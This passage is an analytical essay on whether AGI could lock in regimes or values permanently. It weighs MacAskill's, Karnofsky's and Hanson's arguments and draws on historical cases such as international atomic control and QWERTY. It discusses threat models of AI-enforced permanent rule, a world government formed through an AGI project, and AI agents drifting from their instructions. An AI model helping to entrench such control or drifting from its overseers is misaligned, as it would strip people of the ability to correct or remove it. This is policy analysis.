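### The arithmetic of survival

If a regime has the same risk *r* of ending each year, its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The table shows how quickly even a small yearly risk compounds.

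| Yearly risk of ending | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | about 1 in a million | practically none |
| 2% | 13% | about 2 in a billion |
| 0.2% | 82% | 14% |
| 0.0001% | 99.99% | 99.9% |

The first two rows are realistic. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, covers the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people. Military regimes had a yearly breakdown risk of about 13 per cent, and monarchies about 2 per cent. The median regime lasted 14 years, but the median for military regimes and those that depended on one man was eight.

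A regime with a 0.2 per cent risk of ending each year would face a tenth of the yearly risk these monarchies faced, but would still probably end within 1,000 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly risk would have to average about 1 in 1.4 million. No adjustment to the methods of past dictatorships would bring the risk close to that level.

Assuming a constant risk of collapse is a simplification, because fragile regimes fall early and the survivors tend to be sturdier. But a regime can be permanent only if its risk keeps falling, however low it starts. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes how that might happen. Suppose the leaders of a world government can make themselves safe for ten years. They could use those years to find a way to stay in power for another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40.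 MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The leaders could start without the technology for permanent rule, as long as what they had kept them in power until they found something better.

Doubling the period each time is not enough to make a regime permanent, though his example seems to suggest it is. If each stage brings a 10 per cent chance of losing power, the yearly risk roughly halves from one stage to the next, but the regime is still certain to fall eventually. If the risk per stage also halves, starting at 10 per cent, the regime has an 81 per cent chance of never falling.

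| Stages completed | Years in power | Chance of surviving, 10% risk per stage | Chance of surviving, risk halves each stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 70 | 73% | 83% |
| 5 | 310 | 59% | 82% |
| 10 | 10,230 | 35% | 81% |
| 17 | about 1.3 million | 17% | 81% |

A regime can last for ever only if its risks of falling in all future years add up to a finite number. The third column would be bad enough in practice, because it gives a regime a one-in-three chance of lasting 10,000 years, which is permanent for any human purpose. But both columns assume that each success makes the next one easier. Many dictatorships have become safer by removing their rivals, but none has kept this up for centuries, because succession, war or an economic crisis brought new dangers the old methods did not address. MacAskill's case depends on AGI removing these dangers faster than new ones appear.

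### What exactly would last

In Geddes and colleagues' data, a dictator's fall ends his regime only about half the time. When a regime falls, another autocracy has followed more often than a democracy has. Iran was an autocracy throughout the twentieth century, but the clerics who took power in 1979 replaced most of the Shah's elite and governed quite differently. A country could in principle stay unfree for a very long time under a series of regimes if it kept failing to build democratic institutions between them, even without loyal machines or a perfect copy of anyone's goals.

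Coups, uprisings, invasions and other forms of coercion ended more than 80 per cent of the regimes built around one man. Loyal AI could prevent many such endings. But most military regimes ended without coercion, usually after elections or because insiders changed the rules. A ruler with loyal AI could still choose to end his regime in these ways, perhaps because he wanted to retire or had come to think that he had been wrong.

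The rulers with the most to gain from permanent rule are the least likely to give up power. After losing office, 69 per cent of the leaders of one-man regimes were exiled, imprisoned or killed, compared with 37 per cent of the leaders of dominant-party regimes. AI that guaranteed a dictator's safety after he stepped down might therefore shorten some dictatorships, a possibility that writers on lock-in rarely consider.

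MacAskill is less concerned with how long a ruler or regime lasts than with whether its values do. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* he describes several ways in which they could, besides institutions run by AGI:

- Rulers might stop dying. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who copied his mind and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies.
- People may be able to choose the values of the beings they create, both AI systems and children. A dictator whose subjects were designed to love him would have no need to watch them.
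- People may be able to fix their own beliefs. A religious zealot could make himself unable to doubt, and social pressure might lead ordinary people to do something similar.
- Invention might slow down because people had already discovered most of what there was to discover, so that fewer surprises upset those in power.
- One person or group might come to hold most of the world's power, and would then face little competition or argument.
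- Defence might become so much cheaper than attack that whoever held a territory could keep it for ever. MacAskill thinks this could be true of whole star systems, in which case the first settlers' share of space would decide who was powerful from then on.

The items on this list are not equally plausible. Societies already shape children's values through schooling, and AI companies already train values into their models, so the second item extends existing practices. Copying a mind or choosing one's own beliefs would require scientific advances that may never happen. Together, the items also make lock-in look more likely than any one of them does, because some could happen without anybody planning a permanent regime.

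Overall, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, which gives a variance of 2,500. A fall of a third, to about 1,667, could mean there is a one-in-three chance of lock-in, where the outcome is settled for good this century, and that the odds otherwise stay the same. It could also mean strong path dependence, where by 2100 one outcome has become 79 per cent likely but the other is still quite possible.

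MacAskill's estimate is therefore not a one-in-three forecast of permanent tyranny, and he offers no calculation for it. He uses Finnveden and colleagues' definition, under which something is locked in once people can be much less uncertain about how it will turn out, and he accepts that this is basically a large amount of predictable path dependence. Readers who take lock-in to mean a regime that nothing can remove will find his conclusions more alarming than his argument justifies.

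### Whether rivals would prevent it

Holden Karnofsky argued in a series of essays that this may be the most important century in human history, partly because AI could lock in the shape of society for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he later called his own discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". He thinks technology could end ageing, natural disasters and most disorder within a country, but he is much less sure that it would end competition between societies, because a government with complete control at home could still lose a war.

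Karnofsky gives three reasons why competition might end anyway. The first society to develop AI that automates research could get centuries' worth of progress ahead of the others in a few months. The great powers might see this coming and divide up the galaxy in advance. Or settlements in space might be so easy to defend that nobody bothers to attack. Each is possible, but the first requires the leader to pull away before anybody can copy, steal or sabotage the new AI. Even with strict export controls, Anthropic hopes for a lead of only a year or two.

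Rivalry would not necessarily produce freedom. Karnofsky suggests that if it continued without limit, the most aggressive and hardest-working beings might fill the galaxy and do little except compete for resources. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson distinguishes two ways values could stop changing. One immortal power could take over and impose its own values, or long competition could make the fittest values the most common. Hanson thinks MacAskill mixes up the two. They call for opposite policies, since a strong world authority could limit competition but might itself become the power that takes over.

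Hanson doubts that anyone will take over, because he thinks it would require a single AI to suddenly get far ahead of everyone else. MacAskill partly answers this in a later essay, arguing that a country could lock in its own system without ruling the world, provided others could not conquer it. Two countries could also agree a treaty and have AI systems on both sides enforce it, if each could inspect the other's machines. Such a treaty might prevent wars, but it could equally protect two dictators from each other forever.

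The more direct route to a single power is a world government that nobody set out to create. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note with tentative proposals, describes how this might happen. The first project to build AGI might quickly go on to build superintelligence. It could then automate most of the economy, disarm other countries and stop them from building their own. The project's governing board would in effect govern the world. According to the note, a private company is the least likely to get this far, since its own government has an army and could take control of it. The note also includes the possibility that other countries might threaten war, or withhold parts needed to make chips, until the project shared its AI.

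The scenario depends on an extremely fast and concentrated advance, and according to the note, nobody knows whether it will be either. If progress is slower, companies and countries will have time to catch up, and governments will have time to bargain. World government is probably the most important condition for strict lock-in, because it eliminates rival states, the cause of collapse that better machines inside one country cannot remove. A permanent regime that controls only part of the world seems less likely, though it would be possible if defence had a large advantage over attack.

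### Whether the machines would stay loyal

Hanson also disputes that immortality implies unchanging values. He points out that nations and firms can outlive their members, but their values still change. Computer programs never die, yet programmers keep changing them, and old ones gradually stop working.

The comparison with software supports his opponents' view as much as his own. A program from 1995 may fail on a modern computer, even though its code is intact, because its surroundings have changed. A regime that could keep its surroundings the same might avoid this kind of failure. Finnveden and colleagues accept that an AI system has to learn about the world to be useful, and that what it learns may change its goals. They suggest frequently returning systems to an earlier, tested state, and having copies that have learned less check those that have learned more. For important decisions,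 the institution could start many fresh copies, explain the facts to each in a different order, and let them debate and vote.

Voting among copies removes random errors but not errors they all share. If one copy abandons the founders' values because of a new argument, all of them may. Finnveden and colleagues reply that the institution could forbid the argument or, in the extreme case, stop philosophy and technological progress altogether. They are most confident that a society could last millions of years if it accepts such stagnation. They consider their claims about storing information and resisting disruption solid, but are less certain about keeping AI loyal. It is reasonable to be less certain about loyalty, especially since developers today cannot reliably keep their AI agents within their instructions.

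The remedies for drift and for foreign rivals conflict. Stopping research to protect a regime's values will leave it behind rivals that continue, but keeping up with them requires exposing its machines to new ideas. Only a regime that has no serious rivals or is very easy to defend can safely stop research. The objections are therefore stronger together than separately. Permanence may still be possible, but it requires several unusual conditions at once.

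Karnofsky argues in reply that, whatever the details, open societies will have more and more chances to become locked in over a long enough time, while even a few years under a government that wants lock-in could be enough to make it permanent. If an open world had a 0.1 per cent chance of becoming locked in each year, its chance of still being open would be 37 per cent after 1,000 years and less than 1 per cent after 5,000 years.

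This argument works only if the locked state has no exit. Suppose a locked world has a 0.01 per cent chance each year of opening again. Over a very long period the world would be locked about 91 per cent of the time, which is terrible, but no single failure would be final. The same arithmetic applies to an open order, which must keep reducing its yearly risk of being overthrown if it is to last.

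### Whether an open order could be locked in

Finnveden and colleagues think some stability would be good. An institution could resist all changes except those made in ways people approve of, such as voting or moral reflection. It would stop a coup but allow a change of government after an election. MacAskill thinks something like this may already have begun with the American founders, who wrote liberal values into a constitution. If AI systems one day enforce institutions based on those values, the founders will have influenced the very distant future.

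The founders also used their constitution to protect the slave trade, forbidding any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. MacAskill compares consulting an AI guardian that holds the original understanding of a constitution to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court. Madison and Hamilton would probably have ruled differently from the judges who declared segregated schools unconstitutional in 1954. Americans became freer partly because later generations could reinterpret the constitution, which a perfectly faithful guardian would prevent.

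A guardian could protect procedures without deciding their results. It might guarantee regular elections, free speech and the right to leave, but set no policy on taxes or religion. Germany's constitution already forbids amendments that would abolish democracy, and few people would call Germany a closed society for that reason. But human judges enforce the German rule, and a later generation could choose different judges or replace the whole constitution. If nothing could remove the guardian, people would have to live with any mistake in its list of protections. Even a sensible list would leave out questions its writers had not thought of, such as whether an AI system may vote, or whether a person who makes a thousand digital copies of himself gets a thousand votes.

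Acemoglu and Robinson's Red Queen effect suggests another problem, because it depends on people continuing to contend with the state. Citizens whose freedoms were guaranteed by a machine guardian would have little reason to organise, and after a century they might not know how. They would be free only as long as the guardian worked. If it could act without constraint, they would not be free at all by Acemoglu and Robinson's definition, however well it treated them. A locked-in open order would therefore have to bind the guardian as firmly as it binds the government, for instance by giving several independent systems the power to block one another.

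Karnofsky calls one of his possible futures "true dynamism", in which people deliberately preserve freedom and unpredictability, perhaps with measures that enforce diversity. Such a world would lock in only the rule that nobody may lock in anything else, which is probably the most that an open order could make permanent while staying open. It would still need an authority strong enough to stop would-be tyrants, and Hanson fears such an authority. MacAskill wants civilisation to spend centuries reflecting before it makes irreversible decisions, but Hanson thinks MacAskill underestimates the danger of a power that could protect this reflection.

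To limit the danger, Forethought's note on world government suggests that a coalition of democracies, rather than one country or company, should govern the first AGI project under temporary rules that the members must renegotiate after a fixed number of years. The member states of Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, once used an interim agreement of this kind. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, so that none could gain power by rapidly increasing its population. Countries outside the coalition would receive large benefits and credible promises that it would respect their sovereignty.

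Temporary rules are a sensible way to avoid permanent mistakes, but Intelsat's members could have built their own satellites if the talks had failed. A coalition that controlled the world's only superintelligent AI would be renegotiating with people who had no alternative, and its leaders could extend the deadline. The promise to renegotiate would be much more credible if several members kept enough computing power, trained staff and armed force of their own to leave.

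## Whether there is a window and when it would close

Prospective members of a coalition to build superintelligent AI would have to secure the means to leave before the coalition built it, while they could still refuse to join. Most arguments for a closing window have this form. They require that several long-run outcomes are still possible, that one of them will later become very hard to change, and that somebody can act before then and roughly foresee how the action will affect the outcome.

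A window for action is useful only if people can foresee the effects of their choices. Suppose a king must name one of his two infant sons as heir this year and can never change his mind. One of them will grow up to be a tyrant. The choice will settle the kingdom's future. The king has a deadline but no useful window, because nobody can tell which son will become the tyrant.

### Critical junctures and Collingridge's dilemma

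Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, define a critical juncture as a fairly short period when people's choices are much more likely to affect an outcome than before or afterwards. The pressures that normally limit leaders loosen for a while, and what the leaders choose then constrains their successors. To compare rival claims about which moment mattered most, they propose a score:

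criticalness = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ / T₀)

P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability afterwards. T₀ is the length of the juncture, and T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. Suppose a new country spends two years writing a constitution, which raises its chance of being a democracy forty years later from 0.3 to 0.9. The score is about 1.6. If the writing took ten years, the score would be 0.75. If it took two years but raised the chance only to 0.5, the score would be 0.35.

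Capoccia and Kelemen offer the score as an aid to thought. Nobody can calculate it for AI, because the outcome hasn't happened yet, but it is a useful reminder that a period can be short without being important. Anyone who says there is little time left also has to argue that a decision now would greatly change the odds.

A period can also be critical for one institution but not for another. The next five years might settle how armies use AI but not how courts do. Claims about "the window for governing AI" are therefore too vague to be true or false unless they specify an institution.

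Capoccia and Kelemen also distinguish critical junctures from tipping points. A cause that builds up slowly may eventually pass a threshold without any short period in which decisions matter far more than usual. The gradual loss of bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues fear fits this pattern. If they are right, there may be a last date for acting, but there is no reason to wait for a decisive moment before starting.

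In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued that people can control a technology easily when it is new, but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, control has become slow and expensive (Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). A window exists only if people learn enough about the harms while the technology is still easy to control.

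Genus and Stirling complain that writers cite Collingridge's dilemma but neglect his remedies. He advised keeping several technical options open, preferring systems that tolerate mistakes, and not relying on a few very large units with specialised infrastructure. A ministry that followed this advice might buy AI from two suppliers and keep some offices working without it.

Regulation since 1980 has worked better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews forty years of environmental and safety regulation and rejects the extreme claim that control always comes too late. Governments did make companies clean up their cars, though only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. They could do so partly because new machines often cause harm in familiar ways. Even a revolutionary engine, for example, emits known chemicals. Nuclear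 power stations were harder to understand, but governments could supervise them more easily because a few competent organisations ran them.

According to the article, a technology is hardest to control when its harm depends on how people react to it, or when its capabilities are diffuse and poorly defined. Most uses of AI fit this description, although the largest data centres, like power stations, are few and conspicuous. Imposing controls late also works only if the damage is gradual and reversible, and people who fear lock-in dispute that it would be.

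MacAskill thinks that control could eventually end altogether. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, published by Forethought, he argues that history may not stay as changeable as it has been. He compares it to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable only until the ball settles. He expects AGI to bring such rapid progress that the technologies for permanent rule would arrive within years or decades of one another. In a summary, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he gives a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will start within ten years.

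The roulette wheel is a good answer to the claim that things will keep changing because they always have, but it is a poor picture of a window because nobody can steer the ball. In MacAskill's other image, which fits better, a ball rolls over hills until it stops in a valley. A small push near a ridge can decide which valley it reaches, but the person pushing has to know what is in each one.

He also points out that rulers have often tried to fix their values permanently, though his examples had mixed results. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars of southern France in 1209, and by 1350 their faith had vanished from Europe. Mary I burned Protestants and ordered the English to attend Catholic Mass, but within a few years Elizabeth I had outlawed the Mass.

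### How firmly early choices stick

Economists have argued for decades about whether early choices persist even when better ones become available. Their favourite example is the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes how inventors arranged the letters partly to stop the metal type bars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival designs had already found other ways to prevent jamming. Then schools began teaching touch typing on QWERTY. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, just as the engineering reason for it was disappearing.

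David names three conditions for this kind of lock-in. The parts of a system must fit together, as a typist's skill must fit the machine. Each new user must make the system cheaper or more useful for the next. And people must have made investments they cannot easily convert to something else.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that QWERTY is about as good as any other layout. David had cited US Navy experiments that favoured a rival keyboard, the Dvorak. According to Puffert's *Path Dependence*, Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the main evidence for a dramatic advantage was dubious, and cited ergonomic studies that found a gain of 2 to 6 per cent at most. But Puffert adds that they never answered David's point about the typing schools. David may still be right about how QWERTY became the standard, though Liebowitz and Margolis were probably right that it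 was not a bad choice.

The larger dispute is about whether people can escape a bad path. In a model by the economist Brian Arthur, which Puffert reproduces, technique A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten people who have adopted it. Technique B is worth only 4 at first but gains 3 for every ten. Newcomers who look only at present value all choose A. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, although B would have been worth 31 if those 90 people had chosen it instead.

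Liebowitz and Margolis argue that a supplier who foresaw this would sell B below cost at first and recover the money later. If value rises evenly between the model's figures, the supplier would have to compensate the first 20 users by a total of 63. If it waited until 90 people had adopted A, it would have to compensate 50 users by a total of about 383. Changing course would then be about six times as expensive, but it would still be possible, and perhaps worthwhile if thousands of users were yet to come, so this is path dependence rather than lock-in in the strict sense.

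Puffert replies that people often lack the foresight this remedy requires, especially when a technology is new. George Stephenson built early railways in England with the track width he knew from a group of coal mines near Newcastle. Most engineers have since preferred wider track, but over half the world's routes still use Stephenson's width, long after the original rails and wagons wore out.

Governments can sometimes coordinate a change that individuals cannot make. Capoccia and Kelemen note that political decisions, rather than drivers' accumulated habits, often settled which side of the road Europeans drive on. Paris made people keep right in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread the rule. In September 1967, Sweden switched all its traffic from the left to the right in one morning, which no group of drivers could safely have done alone.

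David's three conditions are more useful than the word "early" for judging claims about AI. A shared identity system could meet all of them. An office's choice of chatbot probably meets none if the office can switch suppliers next month. AI may make switching cheaper by rewriting old software. But David mentions that the Apple IIc had a built-in switch that changed its keyboard to Dvorak, and most people still typed on QWERTY because that was what they had learned. Agencies that let AI decide cases could also find it hard to change, even if new software became cheap, if no official remembered how to judge a case.

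David himself said that his story did not establish how much of the world works this way. Neither side of the dispute gives a reason to expect that all important choices about AI will become hard to reverse, or that they will do so by the same date.

### International control of the bomb, 1945–1949

The campaign for international control of atomic energy is probably the best historical test, because many well-informed people thought the world had only a few years to choose. In June 1945 a committee of scientists led by James Franck warned the American government that secrecy would not protect its lead. They thought other nations might catch up in three or four years, and that an arms race would follow unless countries agreed on controls. After Hiroshima, Albert Einstein called for a world government, and atomic scientists and other writers published a book of essays called *One World or None*.

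A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its most influential adviser, published a plan in March 1946. An international authority would control the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries could run safer activities, such as research reactors, under licence. The committee did not think inspection alone would work, because a country could switch its nuclear industry from electricity to weapons. If only the authority could run dangerous plants, any national one would itself be a warning.

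Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen to negotiate, presented a revised plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He told the delegates that they had to choose between world peace and world destruction. His version added guaranteed punishment for violators and removed the great powers' right to veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had, but only once the controls were working.

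Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, then work out controls. Each side wanted the other to take the first large risk. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and abandon its own programme while the United States still had bombs, and the Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

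On 1 July 1946 the United States tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll while the talks continued. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing because the plan could not work without Soviet cooperation. The commission suspended its work in July 1949, and on 29 August the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

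The Franck committee had been right about the length of the American lead, whereas General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, had expected it to last as long as twenty years. The campaigners were also right that one option would disappear. After 1949 nobody could put all dangerous nuclear plants under an international authority before a second country had the bomb.

It is much less clear whether that option was ever open. Stalin ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. The historian David Holloway argued in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if the Americans had been more open with him. Capoccia and Kelemen recommend testing such cases with alternatives that the people involved considered and narrowly rejected. A plan that kept the veto would pass this test, since Acheson objected to Baruch's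 attack on the veto, but a scenario in which Stalin was willing to give up the bomb would fail it.

The campaigners' larger mistake was about what would happen if they failed. In *The Future of Man* (1951), the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human life extinct, civilisation collapsed into barbarism, or one government ruling the world and holding all its major weapons. None of these happened. Governments instead adopted controls piecemeal, after the supposed deadline, and these were much weaker than the 1946 plan. They created an international inspection agency in 1957, banned most nuclear tests in 1963 and agreed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968. The world's stockpile still grew to about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s before falling to about 12,000, and nine countries now have the bomb.

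Believing in the deadline was also dangerous. In 1946 Russell argued that, while only the United States had the bomb, it and its allies should press the Soviet Union to join a world government, even at the risk of war. If Truman had taken this advice, he might have started the war Russell wanted to prevent.

### The early internet

Many people made nearly the opposite mistake about the internet in the 1990s, thinking it would favour open societies almost automatically, so nobody needed to hurry. In February 1996 the writer John Perry Barlow told governments in *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* that they had no sovereignty there. That same month, China's government ordered all international internet traffic to pass through channels it had approved. Four years later President Clinton was still joking that controlling the internet in China would be like nailing jelly to a wall.

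Optimists about the internet were right that cheap communication would help people organise and learn what their governments wanted to hide. Tunisian protesters, for example, used Facebook to spread videos before Ben Ali fell in 2011. But the optimists wrongly assumed that governments would always struggle to control the internet. Governments learned to filter traffic and pressure companies to remove posts, and it remained unclear whether the internet would weaken or strengthen their control for much longer than its supporters or opponents had expected.

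Some early decisions did last. Also in February 1996, the US Congress passed a law, known as Section 230, that protects websites from most liability for what their users post. Enormous companies grew up depending on the law and became its powerful defenders. Congress narrowed the protection in 2018 but has kept most of it. A law on AI that lasted as well could shape the industry without closing the window in the strict sense, because lawmakers could still repeal it in any year, as they could Section 230.

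### What survivors can learn

The world has so far avoided nuclear ruin, but that does not show that warnings of ruin are false alarms. If the Cuban missile crisis had ended in nuclear war in 1962, few historians would have been left to study the predictions. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during the crisis at between one in three and even. If he was roughly right, the people who predicted ruin were not foolish, and the world avoided it partly by luck.

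Suppose somebody in 1945 gave equal credit to two views, one putting the chance that nuclear war would destroy civilisation by 2000 at 50 per cent and the other at 5 per cent. Survival until 2000 should lower their confidence in the gloomier view from 50 per cent to about 34 per cent (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.95)), so it is real but modest evidence against that view. Some philosophers would lower it even less, because nobody could have lived to observe the other outcome. Near misses are better evidence because people survive to observe them.

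People also overlook cases where governments acted in time. Before any country had deployed nuclear weapons in orbit, governments agreed in 1967 not to station them there. Hardly anyone remembers this as an example of using a window in time, because nothing happened afterwards. A list of famous warnings is therefore likely to contain too many false alarms and too few successes. For a similar reason, Capoccia and Kelemen advise researchers to include cases where a crisis could have brought great change but did not.

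### How much time forecasters see

AI has improved quickly by almost every measure. METR, an American research organisation, estimates the length of tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and later measurements, that length rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for a version of Claude Mythos tested in March 2026. METR calls figures above 16 hours unreliable, because it has too few tasks that long.

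Recent estimates have the horizon, the length of tasks AI can complete half the time, doubling about every four months, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If the trend continues from 16 hours in March 2026, AI would reach tasks that take a person a year of work (about 2,000 hours) in mid-2028 at the faster rate and in spring 2030 at the slower one. But an AI that succeeds half the time on well-defined tasks is still far from being able to replace a worker, let alone a government.

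AI that improves AI could make the trend steeper. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1 per cent in February, though people still supervised it and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test in which AI agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

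Forecasters disagree by decades. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, the AI Futures Project imagined superintelligence arriving by the end of 2027. Its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, later that year put his own estimate at around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, reported much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it came by then, a median date of 2050, which implies roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050.

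Part of the gap comes from definitions. The institute asked about a demanding standard, AI that is better than 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. It has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The AI Futures Project's early scenario looked too fast to its authors within months. Neither group's record justifies treating one date as settled.

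Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told CNN in August 2025 that a reasonable bet was that AGI would arrive in five to twenty years. He had earlier thought it might take thirty to fifty. His newer range would leave a government between one and four terms to act. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be only one or two years away, but could also take much longer. In September 2026 he wrote that AI was starting to improve itself "across the industry".

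### Why a date for AGI is not a date for lock-in

These dates are all forecasts of what AI will be able to do. A permanent regime would also have to replace people with that AI and hold off its rivals. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI leaves out physical jobs, so AI could meet it while there were still hardly any robot soldiers. Organisations also take time to adapt, even to very good AI.

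The critical date could come before AGI as well as after it. MacAskill thinks it is probably already possible to reach lock-in escape velocity, the point at which each period in power lets a regime secure a longer one. If he is right, waiting for AGI before acting would be a serious mistake.

Lock-in is less likely than the events that might lead to it. MacAskill puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at one in three. If the chance of lock-in following soon afterwards were one in four, a figure invented here for illustration, the chance of both would be about 8 per cent. A government should take a risk of that size very seriously, but it could not plan as though lock-in were certain.

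Karnofsky argues that the period could matter enormously even without lock-in, because it might be the last chance to shape the change from a world people run to one they don't. This is a reasonable case for acting early, and it requires less proof than an argument that depends on lock-in. It also gives less support to the claim that the next few years are humanity's only chance, since later generations could still correct some of the results.

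### Acting now or waiting

How much these uncertainties matter depends on what people would learn by waiting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a parliament has to decide who may inspect and switch off the AI system that its police use. One of two possible rules is much better, but the members are not sure which. If they decide now, they have a 0.6 chance of picking the better rule. If they wait five years, what they learn will raise that chance to 0.8. But by then they may have lost the power to decide, perhaps because the police can no longer work without the system and its supplier refuses to change it. They assign a lost choice a value of zero.

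If *q* is the chance of losing the choice, waiting gives a 0.8 × (1 − *q*) chance of ending up with the better rule. This is more than 0.6 only if *q* is below 0.25. A 25 per cent chance over five years is about 5.6 per cent a year.

The threshold depends on the assumptions. If waiting would raise the chance of a good decision to just 0.65, parliament should wait only if *q* is below about 8 per cent. If losing the choice would still leave a 0.3 chance of getting the better rule by luck, parliament should wait if *q* is below 40 per cent.

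Parliament's decision can depend on how much it trusts each group of forecasters. Suppose it thinks the chance of losing the choice is 40 per cent if the fast forecasts are right and 2 per cent if the slow ones are. If it thinks both are equally likely to be right, the average chance is 21 per cent and it should wait. If it thinks the fast forecasts are twice as likely to be right, the average is about 27 per cent and it should act. Two sensible people can therefore read the same forecasts and give opposite advice because of a fairly small difference in judgement.

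Parliament could also adopt a provisional rule now and review it in five years. If it can still choose then, it can pick whichever rule looks better, with a 0.8 chance of being right. If it can no longer choose, it keeps the provisional rule, which has a 0.6 chance of being the better one. The table compares the three options.

| Chance of losing the choice | Decide now for good | Wait five years | Provisional rule, then review |
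|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 25% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

The provisional rule is best in every row, so parliament does not need to know how fast AI will advance before it acts. This is a numerical example of Collingridge's advice about correctable decisions. The result assumes that the first step has only small drawbacks and that parliament can reverse it, but provisional rules often acquire defenders, as Section 230 did. If the chance of losing the choice is only 5 per cent, waiting is better when the provisional rule has more than about a 16 per cent chance of becoming irreversible.

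The example also shows why some early steps are safer than others. Requiring the police to keep records that an outside inspector can read leaves nearly every later option open, so parliament can change course if it has misjudged the danger. Giving one new agency sole control of the country's computing power might be very hard to undo.

### Signs to watch for

If the window is closing, decisions should become harder to reverse. Governments could measure this by having an agency work without its AI system for a week each year, or move some of its work to another supplier. If the move takes two months in 2027 and two years in 2032, the agency is losing its ability to change suppliers. Another sign would be parliaments repeatedly renewing temporary rules without debate because nobody can say what would replace them.

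The number of people whose cooperation a leader needs is harder to measure but more important. If a president could use force at home with the help of a few dozen engineers instead of thousands of officers, the time to limit that force would be running out. It would also be a bad sign if, once AI did most of its research, the leading AI developer's advantage grew from months to years and rivals could no longer copy its advances.

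If agencies are still replacing AI systems at reasonable cost ten years after adopting them, and rivals are still catching up within months, people who said there was only a short time to choose will have been wrong about those choices. The future will have stayed open past their deadline, as it did in many respects after 1949.

It could also turn out that nobody's choices made much difference. American states already have different rules for AI companies, and countries differ even more in how they let their police use AI. If places that started out alike but chose different rules had much the same freedoms in the late 2030s, either the rules were too weak or something else determined the outcome. If some had become less free than others and could not catch up by copying the others' rules, that would be strong evidence that they had missed a window.
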